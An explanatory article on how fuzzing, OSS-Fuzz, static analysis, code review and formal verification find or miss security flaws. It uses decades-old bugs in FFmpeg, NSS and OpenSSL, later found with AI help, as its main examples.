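# What decades-old bugs found by AI reveal about the limits of fuzzing and code review

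## How software is checked for security flaws

Software security testing is the search for mistakes in a program that an attacker could exploit. Developers have long relied on four methods. Fuzzing runs the program on a very large number of machine-generated inputs. Static analysis uses another program to examine the code. In expert review, developers read the code themselves or hire specialists to read it. Formal verification, used for a small amount of critical software, proves mathematically that the code meets a written specification. Since about 2024, developers have also had AI search, in which a language model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to test for it.

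In 2026, AI search found 16- to 27-year-old flaws in widely used software, including the OpenBSD operating system, the FFmpeg video library and the firmware of most servers. People had been checking that software for years. Whether the flaws count against the older methods depends on what each method examines and how strongly finding no flaws with it suggests that there are none.

### Vulnerabilities and memory errors

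A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to crash a system, control it or read data from it. Most bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities because attackers can't use them in these ways. A publicly known vulnerability usually has a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

Many of the worst vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the intended area. Suppose a program sets aside a buffer, a stretch of memory, with ten slots and copies into it whatever items arrive from the network. If a sender supplies eleven items and the code doesn't compare the count with the size of the buffer, the eleventh is written just past the end, in memory meant for something else. The languages C and C++ don't prevent this.

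The effect depends on what that memory held. If it was unused padding, the program carries on and nobody notices. If it was a number the program needs later, that number is now wrong. If it was the address of the next instruction to run, whoever chose the eleventh item has some control over the computer. The padding case is the difficult one for testing, because the program's output is correct despite the flaw.

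*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, points out that operating systems, web browsers and core utilities are mostly written in C and C++. Newer languages such as Rust block most memory errors, though Rust's "unsafe" keyword lets a programmer handle memory directly. Imtiaz and colleagues found that about 40 percent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects involved memory, according to a summary in *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026). The memory vulnerabilities averaged 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, compared with 6.6 for the rest.

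### Fuzzing

In the early 1990s Barton Miller and colleagues fed random strings of characters to 88 programs and crashed more than 24 percent of them. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of fuzzing to that experiment. Miller's group had no information about what happened inside the programs. Most fuzzers now in use, such as AFL++ and libFuzzer, get some of this information by measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed, and use it to choose which inputs to try next. To measure coverage, they rely on small markers that the compiler inserts into the program to record which parts ran.

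A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and then goes round a loop. *LLAMAFUZZ* (2024), a paper on adding language models to fuzzers, divides the loop into four stages:

1. The fuzzer picks a seed from its queue.
2. It mutates the seed, for example by flipping bits, deleting a chunk or inserting a byte sequence from a list that the tester supplied.
3. It runs the program on the result.
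4. It looks at what happened. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the input away.

The fuzzer repeats this, often thousands of times a second. It makes more mutants from some seeds than from others, according to a rule called the power schedule, which *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes.

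Keeping the inputs that reach new code can get a fuzzer past checks that random guessing would almost never pass. Every PNG image file begins with the same eight bytes, and a PNG decoder rejects any file that doesn't. A fuzzer guessing all eight at random has one chance in 2<sup>64</sup>, about 18 billion billion, of passing this check. If the decoder compares the bytes one at a time, an input with the right first byte gets further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and works on the second byte. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that always mutates the right position needs on average about 8 × 256, or 2,048, tries. If the decoder compares all eight bytes in one operation, a partly right guess reaches no new code and the advantage disappears. Testers then supply a real PNG file as a seed, or use a fuzzer like the one in *PrescientFuzz* (2024), which records the values that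 the program compares its input with and tries inserting them.

A fuzzer produces only bytes, so a small program called a harness passes each input to chosen functions in the code under test. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of libpng, a library for PNG images, whose harness loads each generated file and processes it as an image. Code that the harness never calls stays untested however long the fuzzer runs. People write most harnesses by hand. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) notes that harnesses often come from a project maintainer or from a testing effort that is sometimes short-lived.

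The fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a run went wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash. It would miss the eleventh item that lands in padding, so testers usually compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and checks every access, so it stops the program as soon as it writes past slot 9. Its alarms are very reliable. When Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had found, all 112 were real. But a memory checker won't catch a login page that accepts any password, because that flaw doesn't break any rule about memory.

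Fuzzing takes a runnable program, a harness and some seeds, and produces inputs that make the program fail. Anyone can rerun such an input and watch the failure, so a positive result is hard to dispute. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it means only that none of the inputs tried through this harness on this build set off this oracle. No fuzzer can try every possible input, since running just the eight-byte ones at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years.

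Fuzzing can miss bugs, partly because it may not run all of a program's code. Coverage reports show which lines it ran. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) includes a report for Avahi, a program that finds devices on a local network. The tests had executed 2,335 of 3,046 lines (76.66 percent) and called 139 of 192 functions, so they provided no evidence about the other 711 lines.

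### OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing takes a lot of computing time and some skill to set up, and volunteers maintain much open-source software. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. A project's developers write the harnesses, which Google calls fuzz targets, and upload instructions for building the program. By default OSS-Fuzz builds the latest version once a day, with sanitizers on, and runs the harnesses across many machines. Developers can also have OSS-Fuzz fuzz each change for about ten minutes when they submit it.

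When a run fails, the service files a report automatically. It then reruns the failing input on older versions of the program, halving the range of versions each time, until it has narrowed down which changes could have introduced the bug. Reports stay private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days pass. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google began attaching AI-written patches, reviewed by its engineers, to some reports on C and C++ projects in July 2026. The paper puts the service's false-positive rate near zero.

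Five months after its launch, OSS-Fuzz had 47 projects and ran 10 trillion test inputs a day, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) progress report. Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 projects in August 2025. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page.

Enrolment does not guarantee that anything is running, though. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 20 percent of the projects are stuck in failed builds, so the service has no new harnesses to run for them. Zhao's group built an AI agent to repair such builds, and maintainers accepted 29 of its patches. Three of those fixed failures more than a year old, and two fixed builds that had never worked.

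Researchers who study the service are wary of treating a lack of bug reports as a sign of sound code. In their comparison of programming languages, Shirai and colleagues kept only the 563 of 1,311 projects that had at least ten fuzzing bugs. Some of the excluded projects had only just joined. The others had run for a long time with almost no bugs found, and the researchers thought a bad configuration or a shallow harness was a more likely reason than an absence of bugs. On that view, reviewers should check a project's harness before they credit its code for a lack of reports.

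OSS-Fuzz seems to do best on new mistakes. Zhu and colleagues, whose work Shirai and colleagues review, examined about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs and found that recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of them. Estimates of how fast the service works are hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues found a median of 5 days between a bug's introduction and its detection. Keller and colleagues, with a larger set of reports, found a median of 324 days between introduction and fix, with the fix itself taking only about two days. Both medians cover only bugs that the service found, so they don't measure how long undetected bugs have been in the code.

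### Static analysis, expert review and formal verification

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. The analyser traces how data could move through the code and checks the result against a set of rules, for instance that a number from outside must pass a size check before the program uses it to pick a slot in a buffer. It then lists warnings, each tied to a place in the code. Since it needs no harness, it can examine code that no test ever reaches, but it often cannot determine whether a path it flags could occur in a real run.

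Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by InfoQ (2026), complains that static analysers produce large numbers of hypothetical bugs that people must sort through at great expense. He also says that fuzzers produce crashes without context, which can sit unresolved for months. A survey by Cui and colleagues, cited by Kato and colleagues, gives some support to his complaint about static analysis. Of 1,600 confirmed vulnerabilities in papers on fuzzing, 39.7 percent had received CVE numbers, compared with 13.2 percent of those from static approaches. The comparison is rough because whether a flaw gets a CVE number depends on somebody requesting one as well as on how serious the flaw is.

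A clean result from most analysers means that the tool found no match for its rules in its simplified model of the program. A "sound" analyser, by contrast, warns about every possible error of a certain type, so when it reports nothing, the code has no errors of that type, as long as the tool's assumptions hold. Sound tools tend to raise many false alarms, and the designers of most everyday tools give up the guarantee to keep the list of warnings short.

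In expert review, people read code to find flaws. Much of this is routine review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the program. Dedicated security audits are rarer, and involve specialists who spend days or weeks on a chosen part of the code. Because reviewers know what the code is for, they can notice flaws that cause no errors when it runs, such as a login page that accepts any password. They record their findings in comments or a written report. If they find nothing, that means only that those people found no flaws in the time they had. There is usually no equivalent of the coverage report, so nobody can tell afterwards which lines a reviewer read closely and which they skimmed.

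Formal verification produces a proof that code satisfies a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do. A computer checks each step of the proof. For the ten-slot buffer, the specification might require that the program write only to slots 0 to 9 for any sequence of arriving items, however long. A fuzzer would test many of these sequences, but a proof covers all of them, including those nobody would think to try.

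A completed proof supports a far stronger claim than a clean result from the other methods, but only about the properties in its specification. A program proved never to write outside its buffers, for example, can still send their contents to the wrong person. The proof also rests on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and any code outside its scope. A failed attempt at a proof does not show that the program has a flaw, because the people or tools attempting it may have missed a proof that exists.

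### How AI came to find old flaws

Google's first results came from adding language models to fuzzing. In August 2023 its OSS-Fuzz team announced that models would help write harnesses. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (20 November 2024) reported 26 vulnerabilities from this work. One had probably been in the encryption library OpenSSL for two decades. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, described a flaw that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found in the database engine SQLite. The team believed it was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The flaw had been introduced recently, and the developers fixed it before it reached a release. In 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had helped it identify another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, before they could use it.

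Many old flaws came to light in 2026. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a security conference talk in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said the company's coding agent had found several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, one of them 23 years old. On 7 April, Anthropic published a report by Carlini and colleagues on flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. They said they had thousands more but could describe only a handful, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent.

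In May, Google's AI found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The project's maintainers published a warning on 22 October. Accounts of the flaw followed in late November, including Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) on 30 November.

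The age given for such a flaw depends on the starting date. The Hacker News first called the firmware flaw 16 years old, counting from code from November 2010, until the two companies traced the faulty calculation to April 2008. The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganized the code in 2010, which is the starting point for the 16-year figure.

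## Why fuzzers miss flaws in code they run every day

A fuzzer finds a flaw only if a single run reaches the faulty code, the run triggers the fault, and an oracle detects the failure. Triggering the fault means putting the program into a state in which that code goes wrong. Coverage measures only whether the run reached the code.

Tests that send up to ten items to the ten-slot buffer run every line of the copying code, so a coverage report marks all of it as tested. But repeating those tests will never trigger the fault, which occurs only with eleven or more items. If the eleventh item lands in padding, only a sanitizer detects the fault.

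In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Cadar (2020) describe coverage feedback as the way to get deeper into the code and sanitizers as the way to identify bugs there. A standard set-up therefore has tools for reaching code and detecting faults, but triggering those faults depends much more on luck.

### Code that no harness reaches

Fuzzers often miss flaws because nobody has written a harness for the code that contains them. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, an article by a GitHub security researcher, gives the example of GStreamer, which the GNOME desktop uses to open audio and video files. In December 2024 the researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, although OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19 percent of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers.

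A project's coverage figure can also leave out code that its users depend on. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and about 60 percent coverage, which the GitHub researcher considered above average. But Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build didn't include that library, and the researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. In Exiv2, a library that reads and writes image metadata, the code for writing metadata was neglected. Testers of media software concentrate on the code that reads files because attackers can most obviously reach it. People were still reporting vulnerabilities in Exiv2 after more than three years of continuous fuzzing.

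In November 2024, Google announced a flaw in OpenSSL, CVE-2024-9143, that was probably two decades old. An ordinary fuzzer had found it using a harness written by a language model. Google's system gave the model the source code of a function and of the code that calls it, and asked for a harness. The model then fixed its own compilation errors, ran the harness, corrected obvious mistakes and sorted the resulting crashes into real bugs and faults in the harness. Google reported the flaw on 16 September, and a fix came out on 16 October. Google thinks none of the existing harnesses, all written by people, could have found it.

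The same system added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. All 26 vulnerabilities that Google reported from this work were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, so a great deal of computing time had gone into retesting the code that the old harnesses reached.

In August 2023, Google said that OSS-Fuzz covered only around 30 percent of a project's code on average. People still quote that figure, but it predates most of the AI-written harnesses. In Google's first trials that year, new harnesses raised coverage of tinyxml2, a small XML parsing library, from 38 to 69 percent. Later figures for single projects vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any of them. GitHub lists 93.03 percent for the compression library bzip2, compared with 19 percent for GStreamer and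 60 percent for Poppler.

Coverage doesn't reliably improve with time, either. Shirai and colleagues found that median coverage across OSS-Fuzz projects rose with the number of fuzzing sessions, with a correlation of 0.962, but the median correlation within individual projects was 0.006, or practically zero. The overall rise may partly reflect which projects have stayed in the service longest. In the encryption library mbedtls, the correlation was −0.99 because developers kept adding code while the number of lines the fuzzers ran hardly changed. Görz and colleagues found an average coverage improvement of just 0.26 percent in their study of ageing harnesses, as summarized by Kato and colleagues.

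Even a good harness may test little of a program that rejects most inputs. Many file formats include a checksum, a number that the program recomputes from the data to detect damage. A fuzzer that changes one byte of the data almost always makes the checksum wrong, and the program discards the file before running the more interesting code. A random change has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching a 32-bit checksum. The GitHub researcher therefore removes checksum tests from the code before fuzzing it.

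### A simple overflow in well-covered code

Code can also appear tested in coverage reports when fuzzers had no chance of breaking it. Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Google Project Zero, found an example in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. To verify a digital signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it would fit, so a longer signature overwrote the memory after the buffer.

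The NSS flaw was a very simple memory error, of a kind AddressSanitizer detects easily. Mozilla and OSS-Fuzz both fuzzed NSS, and Google's Chrome team had done its own fuzzing until 2015. Ormandy found that the fuzzing covered the vulnerable area well. The original code dated from October 2003. A reorganization in June 2012 made it exploitable, and the flaw remained until 2021.

The fuzzers missed the flaw because testers had assigned decoding and verification to separate fuzzers. One fuzzer generated data in the format that certificates use and passed it to the decoder, then discarded the decoded objects without using them to verify a signature. Other fuzzers ran the verification code, but with fixed certificates written into the harness, and varied only the network messages around them. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the fuzzers, so its report showed both decoding and verification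 as tested, although no fuzzer could pass an oversized signature from the decoder to the verification code.

Ormandy recommended separate coverage figures for each fuzzer, and harnesses that use the objects they decode. He also criticized a 10,000-byte limit on fuzzer inputs, since a server can present a certificate of up to 16,777,215 bytes. The 10,000-byte limit probably wasn't why the fuzzers missed this flaw, because a few kilobytes were enough to cause the overflow.

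### Why rare values are hard to find

Even when a run reaches faulty code, the fault may appear only if a 32-bit number in the input has one exact value out of 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4,294,967,296. A fuzzer that guesses at random 10,000 times a second needs about five days on average to find it. If the fault needs two independent 32-bit values at once, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities and the average wait is about 58 million years. Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines by 2020, according to Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, but 25,000 machines guessing at that rate would still need more than 2,300 years on average.

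Coverage feedback can shorten such a search, as it did with the PNG signature. Böhme (2023), in a talk on the efficiency of fuzzing, uses a program that crashes on the four characters "bad!" and checks them one at a time. Four characters take up 32 bits, so random guessing needs about four billion inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs about 10,000:

- To get the "b", the fuzzer must pick the right one of four positions and the right one of 256 values. The chance is one in 1,024. Success opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the input as a seed.
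- It now has two seeds and picks the useful one half the time, so the "a" takes about 2,048 tries.
- With three seeds the "d" takes about 3,072, and with four the exclamation mark takes about 4,096.

The total is 10,240 tries, which takes about one second at 10,000 tries a second. Böhme says a fuzzer that favours the seeds on rarely used paths can do it in about 4,000.

If the program compares all four characters in one operation, the search takes five days again, unless the fuzzer records the values being compared and inserts them.

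That remedy doesn't work when the dangerous value never appears in a comparison. GitHub gives the example of a small web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number sent by the client, so it divides by zero if the client sends 4,312. The fuzzer had run the function 1,910 times without hitting that number, and the coverage report showed the function as fully tested. Recording comparisons wouldn't have helped here, but an option that tracks the values used in divisions would have.

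The researcher's more general remedy is to split a variable's possible values into ranges and count each range as a separate branch, so that reaching a new range registers as new coverage. Doing this for every variable would create too many paths for the fuzzer to explore, so the tester has to choose the variables that matter. That requires some suspicion of where the flaw might be.

A fault can also depend on the route taken through the code. Most fuzzers record which jumps between blocks of code have occurred, but not their order or which functions led to them. Ormandy illustrates this with a program in which two commands call the same memory-writing function, one with a fixed, safe length and the other with a length taken from the input. The safe command runs all the code that the dangerous one does, plus a little more, so a fuzzer that has already run the safe command records no new jumps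 for the dangerous one and may discard the input. Ormandy found the NSS flaw with a fuzzer that also tracked the chain of function calls, though he doubted that this was necessary.

Some bugs also depend on settings outside the input. Galloway (2024) found an overflow in dav1d, a video decoder used in web browsers, that occurs when the program decodes with several threads. A harness that always uses one thread can run the affected code indefinitely without triggering the overflow. In cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, an AI-written harness from Google exposed a vulnerability in a function that already had its own harness. Google explains that the same lines can behave differently under different flags and configurations, which line coverage doesn't record.

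Other flaws appear only with more data or more time than fuzzers allow. AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte by default, according to GitHub, while triggering a flaw in the XML library libxml2 takes an input larger than 2 gigabytes. In Poppler, a counter that tracks how many parts of the program are using an object can wrap round to zero after 2<sup>32</sup> increases, and the program may then free memory still in use. A demonstration of this flaw took 12 hours, whereas fuzzers typically stop a run after 1 to 10 milliseconds so that they can try hundreds or thousands of inputs a second.

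### The FFmpeg flaw

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a widely used video format, combines several of these difficulties. An H.264 frame consists of macroblocks, squares of 16 by 16 pixels, grouped into one or more slices. While decoding, FFmpeg applies a filter that sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring macroblock. It may use them only if the neighbour belongs to the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table with the slice number for every macroblock position in the frame.

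Carlini and colleagues explain how the check goes wrong. Each entry in the table has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't cap it. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with a marker meaning that no slice owns the position yet. The programmers wrote this marker as −1, which sets every bit to one, so each 16-bit entry reads as 65,535.

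Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers stay far below the marker value, 65,535. But a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, includes a slice with that number. When the decoder processes a macroblock in that slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up the position next to it, where there is no macroblock. It finds 65,535, which matches the current slice, so it treats the missing neighbour as real. It then writes outside the memory it has set aside, and the program crashes.

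The confusion over −1 is the mistake from 2003, which entered FFmpeg with the H.264 decoder. Carlini and colleagues don't say which part of the 2010 reorganization turned it into a vulnerability. They rate the flaw below critical severity because an attacker could write only a few bytes out of bounds and would find it hard to turn that into a working attack.

The faulty comparison gives the right answer in every normal video, so running it wasn't enough to expose the flaw. A fuzzer could reach the line with almost any valid H.264 file. After that, an input with 300 slices ran the same code as one with three. The fuzzers that Böhme and Falk studied give some credit for running a known branch more often, but AFL puts all counts of 128 or more in one group, so inputs get no further credit between 128 and 65,536.

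The usual tricks for finding special values probably wouldn't have worked either. The slice number is a running count that the decoder keeps, so the file has no field where a fuzzer could insert 65,535. The fuzzer would have to build a frame with enough slices to reach that number, which at ten bytes a slice would take up 655,360 bytes, close to two thirds of AFL's limit. Testers reached the code and always had a way to detect the fault, since AddressSanitizer reports this kind of write immediately, but they never triggered it.

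Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that automated testing tools "had hit" the affected line of code in FFmpeg five million times. Accounts of the flaw often mention this figure, which counts executions of the line rather than tests. A single video can run a line many times. A full-HD frame has 8,160 macroblocks, so if the line runs once per macroblock, about 613 frames, or 25 seconds of ordinary video, would produce five million hits. Fuzzers use much smaller files, so this isn't an estimate of how much testing FFmpeg received. The announcement doesn't name the tools or say how many inputs they tried.

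The mechanism supports the claim that coverage-guided fuzzers had nothing to lead them towards a frame with 65,536 slices. Five million hits with small slice numbers gave no better evidence about that case than five would have. This claim is narrower than that of Carlini and colleagues, who see the flaw's long survival as a sign of a qualitative difference between language models and earlier methods.

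### Faults that no alarm reports

AddressSanitizer could have caught the overflows in NSS and FFmpeg if a test had triggered them. Many other vulnerabilities, such as a login page that accepts any password, don't cause a crash or a sanitizer error, so a fuzzer can trigger one and discard the input without reporting it.

*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) compared the types of bugs that OSS-Fuzz reports with the types of vulnerabilities that the same projects had published. Of 18,794 fuzzing bugs from projects with at least one suitably classified vulnerability, only 1,731 (9.2 percent) were of a type that the project had also published as a vulnerability. The published vulnerabilities included errors in permissions, password handling and cryptography, categories that the researchers found too broad to match to any type of crash.

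The 91 percent is a share of the fuzzing bugs, and the comparison covers types of flaw, not individual flaws, so it doesn't show that fuzzers miss 91 percent of vulnerabilities. Fuzzing may also reduce the overlap by catching memory errors before a release, so nobody publishes them as vulnerabilities. Still, the low overlap fits the view of Keller and colleagues that developers shouldn't rely on fuzzing as their main protection.

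Testers can help a fuzzer notice more flaws by adding checks, called assertions, that stop the program when something happens that never should. The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found triggered one of these assertions. Google Project Zero notes that the check exists only in debugging builds, so the version that users run would have continued and written to the wrong place in memory. An assertion has to state what the program should do, which a fuzzer can't work out from crashes alone.

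Developers ignore some of the problems that fuzzers report. Fuzzers flag inputs that take too long to process, and many of these reports are false alarms. GitHub advises developers to check them anyway, because a few reveal inputs that an attacker could use to tie up a server.

### What studies of OSS-Fuzz measured

OSS-Fuzz keeps records on hundreds of projects, so researchers can look beyond single cases. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and concluded that the service often finds bugs quickly and developers often fix them quickly. Their median detection time was 5 days, compared with the 324 days reported by Keller and colleagues, partly because the studies used different data. Ding and Le Goues used the service's own records, while Keller's group searched each project's history for the change that introduced the bug, including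 changes made before the project joined OSS-Fuzz.

Keller's group could trace 8,114 of 44,102 issues to the change that introduced them, and 47 percent of those issues predated the project's use of the fuzzing service. New reports fell over time in 94.6 percent of projects, but in only 51.9 percent once the researchers excluded bugs that had been there from the start. A drop in bug reports after a project joins therefore reflects the fuzzer working through old bugs more than developers making fewer new ones.

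Shirai and colleagues found the same early rush of bugs in 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. About 36 percent of projects had a bug in their first session and 20 percent in their second. By the 26th session the share was below 5 percent. It then stayed around a median of 2.19 percent rather than falling to zero, partly because developers kept changing the code. At that rate, an average project fuzzed once a day would still have about eight sessions a year with a bug.

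The study also linked 5,465 bug reports to coverage figures from the same version of the code. Coverage had risen in 51.6 percent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 20.6 percent of those that didn't. It had fallen in 27.9 percent of the successful sessions, which the researchers attribute to large changes in the code. It was unchanged in only about a fifth of the successful sessions, compared with 61 percent of the others. Fuzzers sometimes find bugs by running the same lines with different data, but they find many more when the code, or the part of it they can reach, has changed.

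These results make low coverage a useful warning sign. It means that large parts of a program have had no testing, and Shirai's group cites earlier work that found a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of bugs detected. High coverage is less informative, since Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that Python projects had higher coverage of newly changed code than projects in other languages but took longer to detect their bugs.

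All of these studies can count only bugs that somebody found, so a flaw like the one in FFmpeg appears in their data as a series of fuzzing sessions that found no bug.

### The rising cost of each new flaw

When a fuzzer stops finding flaws, its owner can run it on more machines. Böhme and Falk studied how much this helps, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two, so the number needed grows exponentially with the number of additional flaws.

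Suppose a program has five flaws, each ten times harder to trigger than the one before, and each machine tries 10,000 random inputs a second.

| Chance that one run triggers the flaw | Average wait with one machine | Average wait with ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 in 100 billion | 116 days | 12 days |
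| 1 in 1 trillion | 3.2 years | 116 days |

In 28 hours, one machine would find two of the flaws on average, ten machines would find three, and a hundred would find four. Most of the extra computing power goes into finding the easy flaws again.

In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google has found nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million and finds five more critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. The need for so many machines protects Google only against attackers who use the same method.

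The evidence fits the rule well, with some reservations. In 25 programs that each had a known vulnerability, the rule accounted for more than 97 percent of the variation in the number of extra vulnerabilities found. But Böhme and Falk simulated larger groups of machines by dividing the times recorded in fuzzing campaigns, so that an event after 32 minutes counted as an event after one minute on 32 machines. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, which would increase the computing power needed for new discoveries even further. The fit was also looser for some measures, falling as low as 73 percent for one type of coverage in six larger programs.

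The rule holds only while the fuzzer and its setup stay the same. A new harness can make it easy to trigger a flaw that no input could trigger under the old one, as happened in OpenSSL.

### Would better fuzzing have found these flaws?

Defenders of fuzzing can reply that testers missed many of these flaws because they wrote too few harnesses, neglected them, and gave the fuzzers too little time. If so, the misses reflect a lack of effort and are weak evidence of what fuzzing can do.

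There is a lot of evidence that harnesses limit what fuzzers find. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding the two related image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. People had already fuzzed and audited both extensively, and one experienced tester thought the easy bugs in ImageMagick were gone. OSS-Fuzz found security issues within hours of each addition, and eventually more than 425 across the two programs. Fuzzing also found the old flaws in OpenSSL and NSS once somebody had changed the set-up. Ormandy saw no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing couldn't have found the NSS flaw earlier. Gao and colleagues, whose work Shirai and colleagues review, studied what stops a fuzzer's coverage from growing and traced 61.7 percent of the obstacles to the design of the harness.

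Limited fuzzing time is a weaker explanation for missed flaws. Böhme and Falk's result implies that returns diminish quickly when the same harness runs for longer, and Google Project Zero failed to rediscover the SQLite flaw in 150 hours of processor time even with a suitable target. Using the time more selectively does help. Kato and colleagues tested a method that adds fuzzing sessions on days when it predicts developers are likely to introduce a vulnerability. In a simulation with 968 vulnerabilities, it needed about 92 extra sessions for each one detected, compared with 172 for a simpler rule.

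It is difficult to test whether fuzzing could have found a known flaw, because a tester who knows about the flaw can easily help the fuzzer find it. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* examines a flaw that OSS-Fuzz had missed in libwebp, a library for WebP images. The author, who leads the development of AFL++, wanted to know whether fuzzing could have found it. The first version of the article reported that it could, but a correction explained that the fuzzer had succeeded because of a partly corrupted file that had got into the starting seeds by mistake.

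Even an expert's harness misses some flaws. The GitHub researcher knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for flaws that take gigabytes of input or seconds of running time to trigger, and recommends static analysis or manual review instead. If a flaw causes no crash, the fuzzer can detect it only if somebody has written an assertion that checks for it.

FFmpeg's flaw is harder to classify. Carlini and colleagues don't describe any attempt to find it with a specially built fuzzer. Such a fuzzer could presumably have found it by generating frames with more and more slices and using AddressSanitizer to detect bad writes. But a tester would first have had to suspect that the number of slices mattered, most likely after reading the code and seeing a 32-bit counter beside a 16-bit table.

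## Why static analysis misses flaws

A static analyser works from the code, so in principle it could detect FFmpeg's mismatched counter and table without a video that triggers the flaw. The hard part is deciding which of the many suspicious places in a program can actually fail.

A sound analyser reports every flaw of the kind it checks for, but its precision, the share of its warnings that point to real flaws, may be low. A tool that warned about every line would be sound but useless. Perfect precision isn't enough either, because a tool could achieve it by reporting one obvious bug and missing the rest.

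### Why no analyser can be perfect

No static analyser can finish on every program, find every flaw and raise no false alarms. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property.

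No analyser can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever writes outside a buffer. Suppose a program has no buffers, and a final line is added that writes to the eleventh slot of a ten-slot buffer. The new program makes this error exactly when the original finishes, so an analyser that could always detect the error could also tell whether the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program.

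Automated reasoning about software therefore generally has to approximate, as Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) explain in their textbook *Static Program Analysis*. Under the theorem, a tool can still be right about a great many programs. The theorem also does not explain why a particular tool missed a particular flaw, because such misses usually have a more ordinary cause.

### An approximation in five lines

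This program reads a number and uses it to pick a slot in the ten-slot buffer, whose slots are numbered 0 to 9:

```c
n = read_byte();      // any number from 0 to 255
ok = (n < 10);
if (ok) {
    buffer[n] = 1;
}
```

The program is safe, but a simple analyser that keeps only one range of possible values for each variable will warn about a buffer overflow. After the first line, the range for `n` is 0 to 255. After the second, `ok` is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). On the third line the analyser narrows `ok` to 1, but it has no record that `ok` depends on `n`, so the range for `n` is still 0 to 255 when the program writes to the buffer.

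The analyser's designers could remove this false alarm by suppressing the warning whenever the program has already compared the slot number with a constant. But if the programmer had typed `n <= 10` by mistake, the program could write to slot 10, just past the end of the buffer. The analyser would suppress that warning too and miss a real overflow.

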